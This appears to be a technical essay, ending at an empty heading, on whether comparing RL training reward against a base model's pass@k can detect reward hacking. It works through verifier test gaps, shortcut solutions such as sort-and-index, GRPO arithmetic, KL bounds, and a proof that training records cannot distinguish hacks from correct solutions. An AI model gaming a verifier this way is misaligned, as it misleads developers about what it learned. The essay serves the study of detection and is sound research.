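# Base-model pass@k as a ceiling check on reinforcement learning training reward

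## The ceiling check and the terms it depends on

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, chiefly mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks every attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more frequent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now use this method. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to satisfy the checking program without doing the task. The reward then rises much as it would if the model were learning the task, so the people training it may not notice.

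The ceiling check could help detect suspiciously high training reward. Before training, developers sample the model many times on each training problem and record the share of problems on which at least one attempt passes. If the reward during training later rises above that share, the check raises an alarm. It relies on a 2025 finding that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve given enough tries. How far to trust the alarm depends on how strictly that finding holds and on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

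### One coding problem

In one small exercise, the model has to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The verifier, the program that gives the training reward, runs the model's code on three lists. The list 4, 9, 7 should give 7, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 3, and the list 10, 5 should give 5. Code that gets all three right scores 1, and any other code scores 0.

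The base model here is whatever model reinforcement learning starts from, even one already fine-tuned to follow instructions. At each training step, the model samples a group of responses to a problem, say eight, called rollouts. In the widely used algorithm GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi set out, the training code takes each rollout's score, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight pass, the mean is 0.25, so the passing rollouts get about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58. The update then makes the passing rollouts more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and the problem contributes no gradient.

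The training reward is the average verifier score of the current model's rollouts on the training problems. On this one problem it is 0.25.

None of the three test lists contains a repeated number. A function that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry therefore passes all three, but on 9, 9, 4 it returns 9 when the answer is 4. A cruder function that uses only the list's length to choose between returning 7, 3 or 5 would also pass. Both are hacks as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term, because the verifier accepts them although they fail the intended task.

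This definition ignores intent, so it counts careless mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Some developers use a narrower definition. The technical report *Occamy-1.0* (2026), on a 35-billion-parameter model, excludes ordinary errors unless the model uses them to influence its evaluation. The wider definition is more useful for the ceiling check because a reward of 1 looks the same whatever produced it.

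The true reward is the share of rollouts that do the intended task, as judged by a trusted grader, which is a stricter test not used in training. For the list problem, the trusted grader might test responses on a hundred more lists, many with repeats. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, as Moya and colleagues assume, the training reward is the share of correct rollouts plus the share of hacks. Suppose that before training 5% of responses are correct and 20% use the sort-and-index shortcut, and that after training 30% are correct and 50% use the shortcut. The training reward rises from 0.25 to 0.80, while the true reward rises from 0.05 to only 0.30.

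Real test suites have gaps like this one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends programmatic rewards partly because flattery does not affect a test suite's result as it can a learned scorer's. That is fair, but a suite can still be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which the original tests accept 15.3% of base-model samples that extended tests reject. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the extended tests had rejected the rest by mistake.

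### What the base model can reach

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem passes, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is average accuracy. When responses are scored 0 or 1, the training reward is the current model's pass@1 on the training problems. A base model that passes a problem one time in four has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of about 0.90 on that problem. At large k, pass@k shows what a model can produce at all, even if only rarely.

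Sharpening means raising the probability of responses that the base model already samples, without adding new ones. For example, if the base model writes a correct duplicate-removing function once in twenty tries and the trained model writes it nine times in ten, training has sharpened the model on that problem. Training has done something other than sharpening if the trained model writes such a function and the base model never did in any number of tries.

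The ceiling is the base model's pass@k on the training problems, and interpreting it requires knowing both k and the grader. In the example, the verifier accepts a quarter of the base model's responses, which gives a ceiling of 0.90 at k = 8. The trusted grader accepts only the correct 5%, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.34 at the same k. The later training reward of 0.80 is below the verifier's ceiling but well above the trusted grader's, so the check correctly flags the run only when it uses the trusted grader.

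### The inference

The check combines two premises:

1. As long as the model earns its reward honestly, RLVR only sharpens, so the training reward does not rise above what the base model reaches in k tries.
2. A training reward above that level therefore needs another explanation, and the explanation is hacking.

The first premise is an empirical generalisation. Its best-known support comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, recently found something similar across 20 released models. The training loop also gives a reason to expect it, because a group of samples with no success gives no gradient, so reward can raise the solve rate on a problem only once the model has sampled a success there, as Yang observes. Changing the objective does not obviously help. *Pass@k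 Metric for RLVR* (2025) shows that even when training optimises pass@k directly, the gradient vanishes where the model consistently fails. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests this dependence by fine-tuning a model towards or away from a target response, such as an exact film quotation, and then measuring how the response's starting probability affects the success of reinforcement learning.

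This mechanism does not fully support the premise, because it ties learning to what the model samples during training, while the ceiling records what the base model sampled beforehand. If the base model writes a correct solution once in a thousand tries, a measurement with 256 samples will probably miss it. A training run that visits the problem forty times with eight rollouts each has a better than one in four chance of hitting it, even if the solution's probability stays the same. That probability may well change, because training on other problems changes the model too. I expect honest exceptions to premise one for these reasons alone, but experiments would have to show how common they are.

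The second premise works by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of alternatives. These include a newly learned skill and a badly measured ceiling, which can happen when the base model has too few tokens to finish its answers.

The argument for premise one also applies to hacks. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If training can only build on what the model samples, that is as true of the sort-and-index shortcut as of the proper solution. If the base model already writes a shortcut occasionally, the verifier will count it as a pass when grading the ceiling, so the shortcut can spread during training without pushing the reward above that ceiling. The check therefore works best either when the hack is new to the model or when a trusted grader has set the ceiling.

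### The whole problem set and single problems

The check can be applied to a whole problem set or to single problems. The set-level version compares the average training reward with the average ceiling over all problems. The per-problem version compares the current pass rate on each problem with the base model's pass@k on that problem. This version is simplest on a zero-pass problem, one where none of the base model's k samples passed, because any accepted rollout there raises an alarm.

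The two versions can give different results. Suppose a set of 100 problems has a ceiling of 0.70. After training, honest solutions contribute 0.60 to the reward, and hacks that nearly always work on eight zero-pass problems contribute another 0.08. The training reward of 0.68 is below the ceiling, so the average version passes, while the single-problem version flags all eight problems. Real hacking can be far more concentrated. In an audit of 4,352 trajectories for Occamy-1.0, all four confirmed hacks came from repeated runs of one task. Four rollouts in 4,352 shift an average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. However, the single-problem version also flags rare correct solutions that the base model's samples missed, just as it flags hacks.

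That ambiguity disappears in one limiting case. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures hacking with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests are deliberately spoiled, either by one wrong expected value or by an added assertion that contradicts an existing one. No correct solution can pass, so every pass counts as a hack. The honest ceiling is therefore zero by construction, and premise one holds without any evidence about how reinforcement learning behaves. On ordinary training problems, a ceiling of zero is only an estimate from k samples.

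### The cost of measuring true reward

Developers need a ceiling because they can't directly observe the true reward at every step. The verifier already computes the training reward, but measuring the true reward takes extra work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematical verifiers, sampled 1,000 training queries at each checkpoint, generated responses and had GPT-4o grade them. With one small fine-tuned model as the verifier, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 iterations. Those grades fell steeply towards the end, which the training reward alone did not show.

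*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task in which the model explains a decision by citing the features behind it, and the true reward can be computed exactly. After 150 training steps against a weakened verifier, the verifier's score on held-out cases was 0.940, while the true reward had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation that exploited the verifier cited eight features, though only three determined the decision. Few practical tasks have a true reward that can be computed exactly.

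Developers of large models mostly rely on audits instead. For *Avalon-M1* (2026), they ran an audit round every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments. They searched for signs of hacking such as attempts to read the grader's files, reconstructed the three best sessions in each environment from the edit history, and confirmed every finding on the raw logs. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers also audited throughout training, after first having an agent search for exploits until it could find no more. One signal in the Occamy-1.0 audits, unusually high reward for little work, resembles the ceiling check. The ceiling check is appealing because the developer samples the base model only once and then compares numbers. It could help auditors decide where to look first, but it would not prove that a model has hacked.

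### Whether anyone has proposed or tested it

No published work appears to propose the ceiling check as an alarm for reward hacking, or to measure how often its alarms would be right. The evidence for and against it is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

Several researchers use the same quantity for other purposes. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound and subtract the trained model's pass@1 from it. They use the difference, which they call the sampling efficiency gap, to judge how well an algorithm exploits the base model's potential. An alarm in the whole-set version of the check corresponds to a negative gap on the training problems. They found a large gap for all six algorithms they compared, so the check would presumably not have raised an alarm on the problems they measured. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*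 (2025) uses pass@k at large k to choose which fine-tuned model to train with reinforcement learning, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests it as a light test of whether such training will be worthwhile.

The closest match to the single-problem version of the check is a curve in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) that tracks training reward on a subset of factual questions labelled "inaccessible@128". The paper studies how reinforcement learning brings out knowledge that a model rarely recalls, so rising reward on these questions is the desired result in that setting.

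Other research covers early warnings of hacking. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when detectable hacking will begin under a given training recipe, and the research group EleutherAI has tried to estimate the probability of an exploit before it becomes common. Both concern the hacks themselves, whereas the ceiling check is a way to infer hacking from a reward that honest training supposedly could not reach.

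*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports a direct but very small test of a related check, a single-seed study of a half-billion-parameter model that plays Wordle. The study used a standard statistic, effective sample size, to measure how much the logged games of an honestly trained model could still reveal about other models. The statistic fell to 0.00 for every confirmed hacker, so it flagged all of them. But it also fell to 0.03 for the best honest improver, below the study's threshold for reliability, which was a false alarm. The hackers had learned from a scripted teacher, after seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, and the comparison model was not a base model in the sense used here. Still, premise one rules out this kind of false alarm, in which a model moves beyond the old data because it has become better at the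 game.

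## The arithmetic of reward above pass@k

The training reward averages the current model's single tries, while the ceiling counts the base model's best of k tries at each problem. This difference in calculation can cause false alarms and missed hacks when the two are compared, whatever turns out to be true about reinforcement learning.

### Estimating pass@k from samples

If the base model passes a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The ceiling for a set of problems is their average pass@k, which depends on more than the average success rate. If every problem has a success rate of 0.5, pass@8 is above 99%, but if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, pass@8 is 50%.

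Developers have to estimate p from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Their estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets of the samples that contain no pass. With four samples, one pass and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no pass, so the estimate is 0.5.

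Chen and colleagues show that substituting c/n for p in the first formula gives a biased estimate of pass@k. The estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so its average over repeated sets of n samples is higher than its value at the true p. For a problem with a 2% success rate, 16 samples and k = 16, the estimate averages 18.8%, while the true pass@16 is 27.6%. A developer who used this estimate would set the ceiling too low and get extra false alarms.

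An unbiased estimate of pass@k requires n to be at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this from a theorem of Kolmogorov's, which shows that n tries allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less. Pass@k has degree k, so a developer with 64 samples per problem can get an unbiased estimate of pass@64 but needs further assumptions to estimate pass@256.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compare ways of making that extrapolation. A common method fits a straight line on logarithmic axes and extends it. They object that the fitted points all come from the same samples and have unequal variances, and that the assumed power law may hold only at large k, or not at all. They instead assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between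 0 and 1, and fit it to the raw counts. Using 10,000 samples in total, their method came far closer than earlier methods to a reference built from 10,000 samples per problem.

They also spend more of the budget on problems that look hard. Under a simpler estimator, their formula for the best allocation gives the most budget to problems with a success rate of 1/(2k), or about 0.2% for k = 256. This also suits the ceiling check, because easy problems contribute nearly the same amount at any large k. But a fitted beta distribution assumes that every problem has some positive success rate, so the fitted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows, whatever the base model can do.

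### A hundred problems

Suppose a training set has 100 problems: 40 easy ones that the base model solves half the time, 30 hard ones that it solves 2% of the time, and 30 very hard ones that it solves once in 2,000 tries. The table gives the expected number solved, which for 100 problems is also the percentage. The last column shows the training reward after training raises the success rate on the easy and hard problems to 95%.

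| Problems | Base success rate | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 4,096 | Reward after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 0.5 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| 30 hard | 0.02 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 28.5 |
| 30 very hard | 0.0005 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| All 100 | | 20.6 | 48.5 | 73.4 | 96.1 | 66.5 |

This run only sharpens and makes no progress on the very hard problems. But its reward of 66.5% is 18 points above the ceiling at k = 16, so the check raises a false alarm. The gap comes from the hard problems, which the base model solves within 16 tries only 28% of the time and the trained model solves in a single try 95% of the time.

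Suppose the model also finds a hack, a shortcut that passes 70% of the time on five of the very hard problems. The reward rises to 70.0%, which is still below the 73.4% ceiling at k = 256, so the check does not flag the hack. It would not flag the hack even if the shortcut worked every time on six of the very hard problems.

The check does classify both runs correctly for k from 91 to 135, where the ceiling lies above the honest reward and below the hacked one. But if the base model solved the hard problems 1% of the time instead of 2%, that range would move to 163–223, with no overlap. To choose k well, a developer would therefore have to know the success rates and the size of the hack beforehand.

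Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best of k samples. The trained model has no oracle, but it has had many rounds of training against those same tests, so its single try can beat an oracle that chooses from only 16 untrained ones. On a single problem that the base model solves with probability p per sample, a model sharpened to a success rate of 0.95 beats the base model's pass@k whenever k is below ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p. To avoid a false alarm, k must therefore be at least 149 on a hard problem and nearly 6,000 on a very hard one. In published comparisons, the base model's pass@k is usually well above the trained model's pass@1, but those comparisons use values of k in the hundreds or thousands.

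### Why there is no strict ceiling

Raising k removes these false alarms, but a large enough k removes every alarm. A language model chooses each token with a softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities and never assigns exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability. If at least one of those responses passes, pass@k on that problem approaches 100% as k grows. In the example, it reaches 96.1% at k = 4,096.

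Yue and colleagues concede that if k is large enough, even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, producing one particular 20-token answer this way would take about 10^94 tries. They respond that the base model succeeds at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. That response is reasonable for comparing two models under the same budget, but it doesn't establish a limit that honest training cannot cross.

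Truncated sampling can give some responses a probability of zero. Yue and colleagues set top-p to 0.95, so at each step the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. The model itself still gives the excluded responses some probability, so a training run that samples without truncation can produce them.

A problem with no passes doesn't establish a strict limit either. If a model fails all n attempts, the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 1.16% for 256 failures, and Wu and colleagues calculate about 0.037% for 8,192. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the approximation 3/n and class a problem as beyond the model's ability after 128 failures, which rules out only success rates above about 2.3%.

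A success rate of 1.16% is high for a training run. At that rate, 40 visits to a problem with eight rollouts each have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, even if the model never improves.

### How far the model has to move

The real constraint may be how far training would have to change the model. This is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which is the average of log(p_trained/p_base) over the trained model's responses, where p_trained and p_base are a response's probabilities under the two models. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

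Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from p to q. Sort all possible responses into those that pass and those that fail. The divergence then splits into three parts, none of which can be negative: the change in the total probability of passing, the changes in relative probability among passing responses and the changes in relative probability among failing ones. Dropping the last two leaves a lower bound:

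KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, the rule that lumping outcomes together cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. Wu and colleagues show that a model can meet the bound exactly by multiplying the probability of every passing response by one factor and that of every failing response by another. Pure sharpening therefore reaches a given reward with the smallest possible divergence from the base model.

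Raising the pass rate from 1.16%, the upper bound after 256 failures, to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.7 nats from the base model. Passing responses become about 77 times as likely, and failing ones fall to a tenth of their former probability. The 3.7 nats are spread over the whole response, so for a response of a little over a thousand tokens, the average is less than 0.004 nats per token.

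The change is probably concentrated at a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics problems, next-token probabilities barely differ from the original model's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. If only 20 tokens in a thousand change, a total of 3.7 nats is roughly enough to shift each of them from an even choice between two options to an 80:20 one, which a model can plausibly do.

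Raising the success rate of much rarer responses doesn't require much more divergence, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Raising a success rate of 0.0005 to 90% takes 6.5 nats, and starting from one in a million takes 12.1. Rao and colleagues read this growth as a warning that learning from rare successes makes training unstable. They found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on the best of two samples, and 20.7 when trained on the best of 16. But larger pools also included more wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so it's hard to attribute the drop to divergence.

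Reversing the bound gives a provable ceiling. Suppose a trusted grader finds no correct response in 256 base-model samples, and the trained model's divergence on that problem is one nat. If the true base rate is at most 1.16%, the trained model's rate of correct responses cannot exceed about 37%. If the verifier accepts 60% of the trained model's rollouts, then at least about 23% of all its rollouts must be hacks. This ceiling is rarely useful for long responses because, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle*, the divergence over a whole sequence generally grows with its length. Small changes in wording can easily add up to 3.7 nats over a thousand tokens, which would raise the ceiling on correct responses to 90%.

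### The cost of finding a rare solution

The KL bound gives the size of the change but not the number of rollouts needed to sample a response worth reinforcing. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G rollouts provides no gradient as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate. For a very hard problem (p = 0.05%) and a group of eight, that chance is 99.6%. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a problem with a 1% success rate needs 100 rollouts on average to yield a gradient, and 229 for a 90% chance of one. By the same calculation, the very hard problem needs 2,000 on average and about 4,600 for a 90% chance.

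Better exploration may not reduce the number of samples needed. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a simplified class of models in which the algorithm can request samples and have them graded. They define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best achievable model and its probability under the base model. Informally, this is the number of base-model samples needed to get a high reward by chance.

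They prove that, unless the penalty for leaving the base model is strong, every algorithm in their framework must draw at least about that many samples in the worst case. Active exploration can greatly reduce how many responses need grading, but it cannot reduce the number of samples below this bound.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) reach a similar result for the kind of algorithm that RLVR uses. They analyse a linear model with exactly one correct response per prompt. If the base model gives that response a probability α, the number of graded rollouts needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does hardly better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. In their simulation, correct responses that started with a likelihood near zero stayed there when the reward depended only on the finished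 response, but became more likely when the reward also checked each token.

These results support premise one in a weaker form. Honest training is unlikely to master problems on which the base model's success rate is far below one over the number of rollouts, unless learning carries over from elsewhere. The amount of training needed rises smoothly as that rate falls, with no cut-off at 256 or any other number. The theory also assumes simplified models, and its worst cases leave out much of the way learning one problem can help with another. Wang and colleagues, for example, argue that practice on single steps can make multi-step problems learnable.

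### Choosing k

Published values of k mostly reflect convention and budget. Yue and colleagues use 256 as their proxy for an upper bound, Wang and colleagues use 128, and Wu and colleagues go up to 16,384 on some tasks. In the example of 100 problems, the ceiling is 69.6% at k = 128, 73.4% at k = 256 and almost exactly 100% at k = 16,384. The hacked run's reward of 70.0% exceeds only the first of these ceilings, so the check would flag it only at k = 128.

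A more principled choice of k is the number of rollouts per problem so far in training. If the model kept its base success rates, pass@k at this value would be the expected share of problems with at least one accepted response. GRPO can't learn directly from problems without one. Apart from luck in sampling, a reward above this ceiling means that learning has carried over from other problems or that some rewarded responses were not counted in pass@k.

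This k rises during training. With eight rollouts per visit, the ceiling in the example is 44.4% after one visit to each problem, 66.2% after 11, 67.1% after 12 and 74.4% after 40. A reward of 66.5% would exceed the ceiling after 11 visits but not after 12. A reward above the ceiling could still be legitimate, since a skill learned on one problem may help with many others, but it would show that direct learning on each problem was not enough to explain the reward. Training methods that give some problems more rollouts than others, as *Knapsack RL* does, would need a separate k for each problem.

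Another option is to match k to the measured divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that picking the best of n base-model samples produces a distribution at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n nats from the base model. A model that copied this procedure with n = k would have a pass@1 equal to the base model's pass@k. A divergence of 3.7 nats would correspond to a k of about 109. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem bounds the divergence of one particular procedure, not the highest reward a model could reach at that divergence. Some of a model's divergence can also come from changes in style that earn no reward.

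*The Coverage Principle* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a single value of k is enough. It replaces the coverage coefficient with a profile over N, the probability that a response sampled from a target model is at least N times as likely under the target as under the base model. How far best-of-N sampling falls short of the target depends on the profile at that N. Plotting the training reward against the whole pass@k curve and reporting the k at which they meet would be more informative. In the example, the honest run meets the curve at k = 91 and the hacked run at k = 136. Neither value is suspicious by itself, but a reward that matched only pass@100,000 would be hard to explain by direct learning.

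Large values of k cause a further problem when the verifier grades the ceiling, because every try gives the base model another chance of a false pass. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect responses, the ceiling at k = 256 in the example rises from 73.4% to 98.0%, which leaves almost no room for training reward to exceed it and trigger an alarm. Rao and colleagues found that false passes were more common on problems that needed more attempts. When human experts re-marked mathematics answers that the verifier had accepted, they rejected 28% of those on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on problems that needed three or four, and 49% on problems that needed five to eight. Two language-model judges rejected no more than about half as many, so an automated trusted grader may not fully correct the ceiling.

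### One average or many separate tests

The problem-set version of the check has low noise. With 256 samples per problem, the ceiling at k = 256 in the example has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A larger training set would reduce this error, as would drawing more than k samples per problem. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during pre-training, derives an approximate formula for the estimator's variance, but the formula gives zero when no sample passes, so it would understate the uncertainty on the problems that matter most here.

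The drawback of an average is that when a run's honest reward is below the ceiling, hacks can add reward without pushing the total above it. At k = 256, the honest run in the example is nearly seven points below the ceiling, partly because it solves the easy and hard problems slightly less often than the base model would with 256 tries.

Checking each problem separately removes the slack but is much noisier. If a developer draws exactly k samples per problem, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is 0 when none passes and 1 otherwise. The trained model can't exceed a ceiling of 1, so the check can only flag problems where no base-model sample passed.

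In the example, about 27 of the 100 problems would have no passes in 256 samples, and nearly all of those would be very hard ones. If training runs 320 rollouts on each and the model doesn't improve on them, about four would still produce an accepted, correct rollout by luck. Suppose the hack works on five of the very hard problems. Roughly 4.4 of those would be zero-pass problems and raise true alarms, while lucky correct rollouts on the other zero-pass problems would raise about 3.4 false ones. Nearly half the alarms would be false, even with no real improvement on these problems.

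Testing many problems at once also weakens the confidence bounds. A problem with a base success rate of 1.16% has a 5% chance of showing no pass in 256 tries, so in a training set of 10,000 such problems, about 500 would show none. To be 95% confident about all 10,000, a developer would have to raise the bound from 1.16% to 4.7% or draw about 1,040 samples per problem.

Requiring repeated success would filter out some lucky hits. A problem with a success rate of 1.16% passes at least twice in a group of eight rollouts only about 0.4% of the time. But this filter works only while the success rate stays the same, and training is designed to raise it. When only one of the eight rollouts passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65, far more than it gives a success on an easy problem. A lucky correct solution can therefore become reliable over the next few visits to the problem, and its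 reward curve may then look like that of a hack.

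## What rewards alone can reveal about hacking

One reward curve can fit both a lucky discovery and a hack. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of extra data, such as longer logs or the gradients behind each update, is enough to distinguish the two. They start from a simple model of how hacks and correct responses contribute to the same reward.

### How reward rises while correctness falls

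As in the list example, the model assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a hack, the training reward is

p = p_G + p_H.

Moving probability from correct responses to hacks does not change the reward. The hacked share, q = p_H/p, is the proportion of accepted responses that are hacks.

Moya and colleagues treat training as a gradient flow, which means that the updates are infinitely small and always follow the exact gradient of the reward. The reward then never falls. Correctness, which equals p(1 − q), falls whenever

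p q′ > (1 − q) p′,

where the primes mark rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. Suppose the reward is 60% and the hacked share is 30%, so correctness is 42%. If the reward rises to 70% and the hacked share to 35%, correctness rises to 45.5%. If the hacked share instead reaches 45%, correctness falls to 38.5%, with the same reward of 70%.

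Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the three groups of responses (correct, hacked and rejected) share the model's parameters. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of their log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that make each group more likely. The log odds of a hack among accepted responses, ln(p_H/p_G), change at the rate

p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

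The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call its first term correctness-to-hack leakage. Leakage is positive when the parameter change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. In the list exercise, for example, learning to sort might help the sort-and-index shortcut more than the proper solution. Negative leakage pushes the hacked share down. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the more common they are, the more strongly each update favours them.

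A small simulation shows the opposing effects of leakage and hack bias. It has eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, so the probabilities can be computed exactly. Leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the hacked share, so they cancel when q is 25%. When the hacked share started at 10%, reward and correctness both rose. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

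The features of the rejected responses can also affect whether hacking takes over. With the starting reward held fixed and the hacked share held at 30%, changing only these features moved the initial leakage from −1 to either +1 or −3. Correctness began to fall early at +1 but kept rising at −3, so hacking can take over in one run and not in another that started with the same pass rates.

Moya and colleagues then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule table. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt included a wrong answer whose last pair was correct. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of correct, hacked and rejected answers. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier's acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

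Hacks don't always take over like this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models verifier errors as noise and finds that incorrect responses die out whenever the verifier accepts correct responses at a higher rate than incorrect ones. As Gupta and Joshi note, such analyses usually assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A repeatable hack breaks that assumption because the verifier accepts it every time. In the digit experiment, correctness collapsed even though the verifier accepted incorrect responses at a lower rate (56% at the start and 99% at the end) than correct ones (100%).

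Ordinary gaps in test suites may be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment with naturally weak test suites, found that the share of accepted errors did not grow in any of its three groups of runs and fell in one.

### Why the training record cannot settle the matter

Suppose two developers train the same model on the list exercise with the same three tests. One will use the function only on lists without repeats, so the sort-and-index shortcut is all she needs. The other needs the function to handle repeats. After training, the reward is 0.80 for both, but the true reward is 0.80 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

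Moya and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 says that no monitor can tell these cases apart from the training record alone. The record can include every prompt, response, score, gradient and set of weights. The proof has three steps:

1. Give both runs the same starting weights and random choices. They draw the same problem and sample the same rollouts. The verifier is the same, so the scores and the update are the same too. Repeating the argument shows that the records match at every later step.
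2. A monitor takes the record as input and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Identical records give identical decisions.
3. The right decision is silence for the first developer and an alarm for the second, so the monitor is wrong for one of them.

If the random choices are independent, the two records still have the same probability distribution. A monitor that catches 90% of the second developer's runs would therefore also raise false alarms on 90% of the first developer's.

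The proof assumes a fixed verifier, fixed prompts, no false negatives and no feedback about correctness beyond the verifier's scores. Moya and colleagues point out that allowing false negatives only adds possible labels, so the two indistinguishable cases remain. The proof does not depend on gradient flow.

The theorem rules out a guarantee across all possible labels, but success on a particular task is still possible. If the prompt asks for the second-largest *distinct* number, a person reading the rollouts would suspect that repeats matter. That person is using knowledge about which responses are correct, which the theorem leaves out. A language model that reads code for signs of cheating can succeed for the same reason.

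A developer who knows that some accepted responses are hacks still cannot tell from the record which ones, because swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on every accepted response leaves the record unchanged. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses. A KL penalty limits how far the hack probability can move from its starting value, but not in which direction. The limit is also loose, since a divergence of one nat allows a change of up to 71 percentage points.

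*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an older form of the idea. In its example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. The reward alone does not show whether the reading for the shower or the one for baking cakes is corrupt. The paper proves that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well.

### What this means for the ceiling check

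Moya and colleagues do not discuss pass@k, so applying their framework to it is an inference. When the training verifier scores the ceiling, the ceiling depends only on base-model samples and their verifier scores, which would be the same for both developers. The proof therefore still holds when the ceiling is added to the record. Comparing training reward with this ceiling provides no information about correctness, and any ability it has to detect hacking comes from premise one, the assumption that honest training cannot reach far beyond the base model.

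Premise one helps by ruling out some of the possible labels. If C is the ceiling and the probability of a correct response cannot exceed it, then

p_H ≥ p − C.

Comparing the reward with the ceiling can establish a minimum rate of hacking, but no useful maximum. If the reward is 80% and the ceiling is 70%, at least 10% of rollouts are hacks. If honest training can exceed the ceiling by up to five percentage points, that minimum drops to 5%. A reward of 65% against the same ceiling doesn't show whether any hacking occurred, since anywhere from none to all of the accepted responses could be hacks.

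Training without hacking may also leave reward well below the ceiling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one, so the model loses solutions that the base model would have found given many tries. Hacks can then make up the lost reward without exceeding the ceiling, and the check won't flag them.

### Who grades the base model's samples

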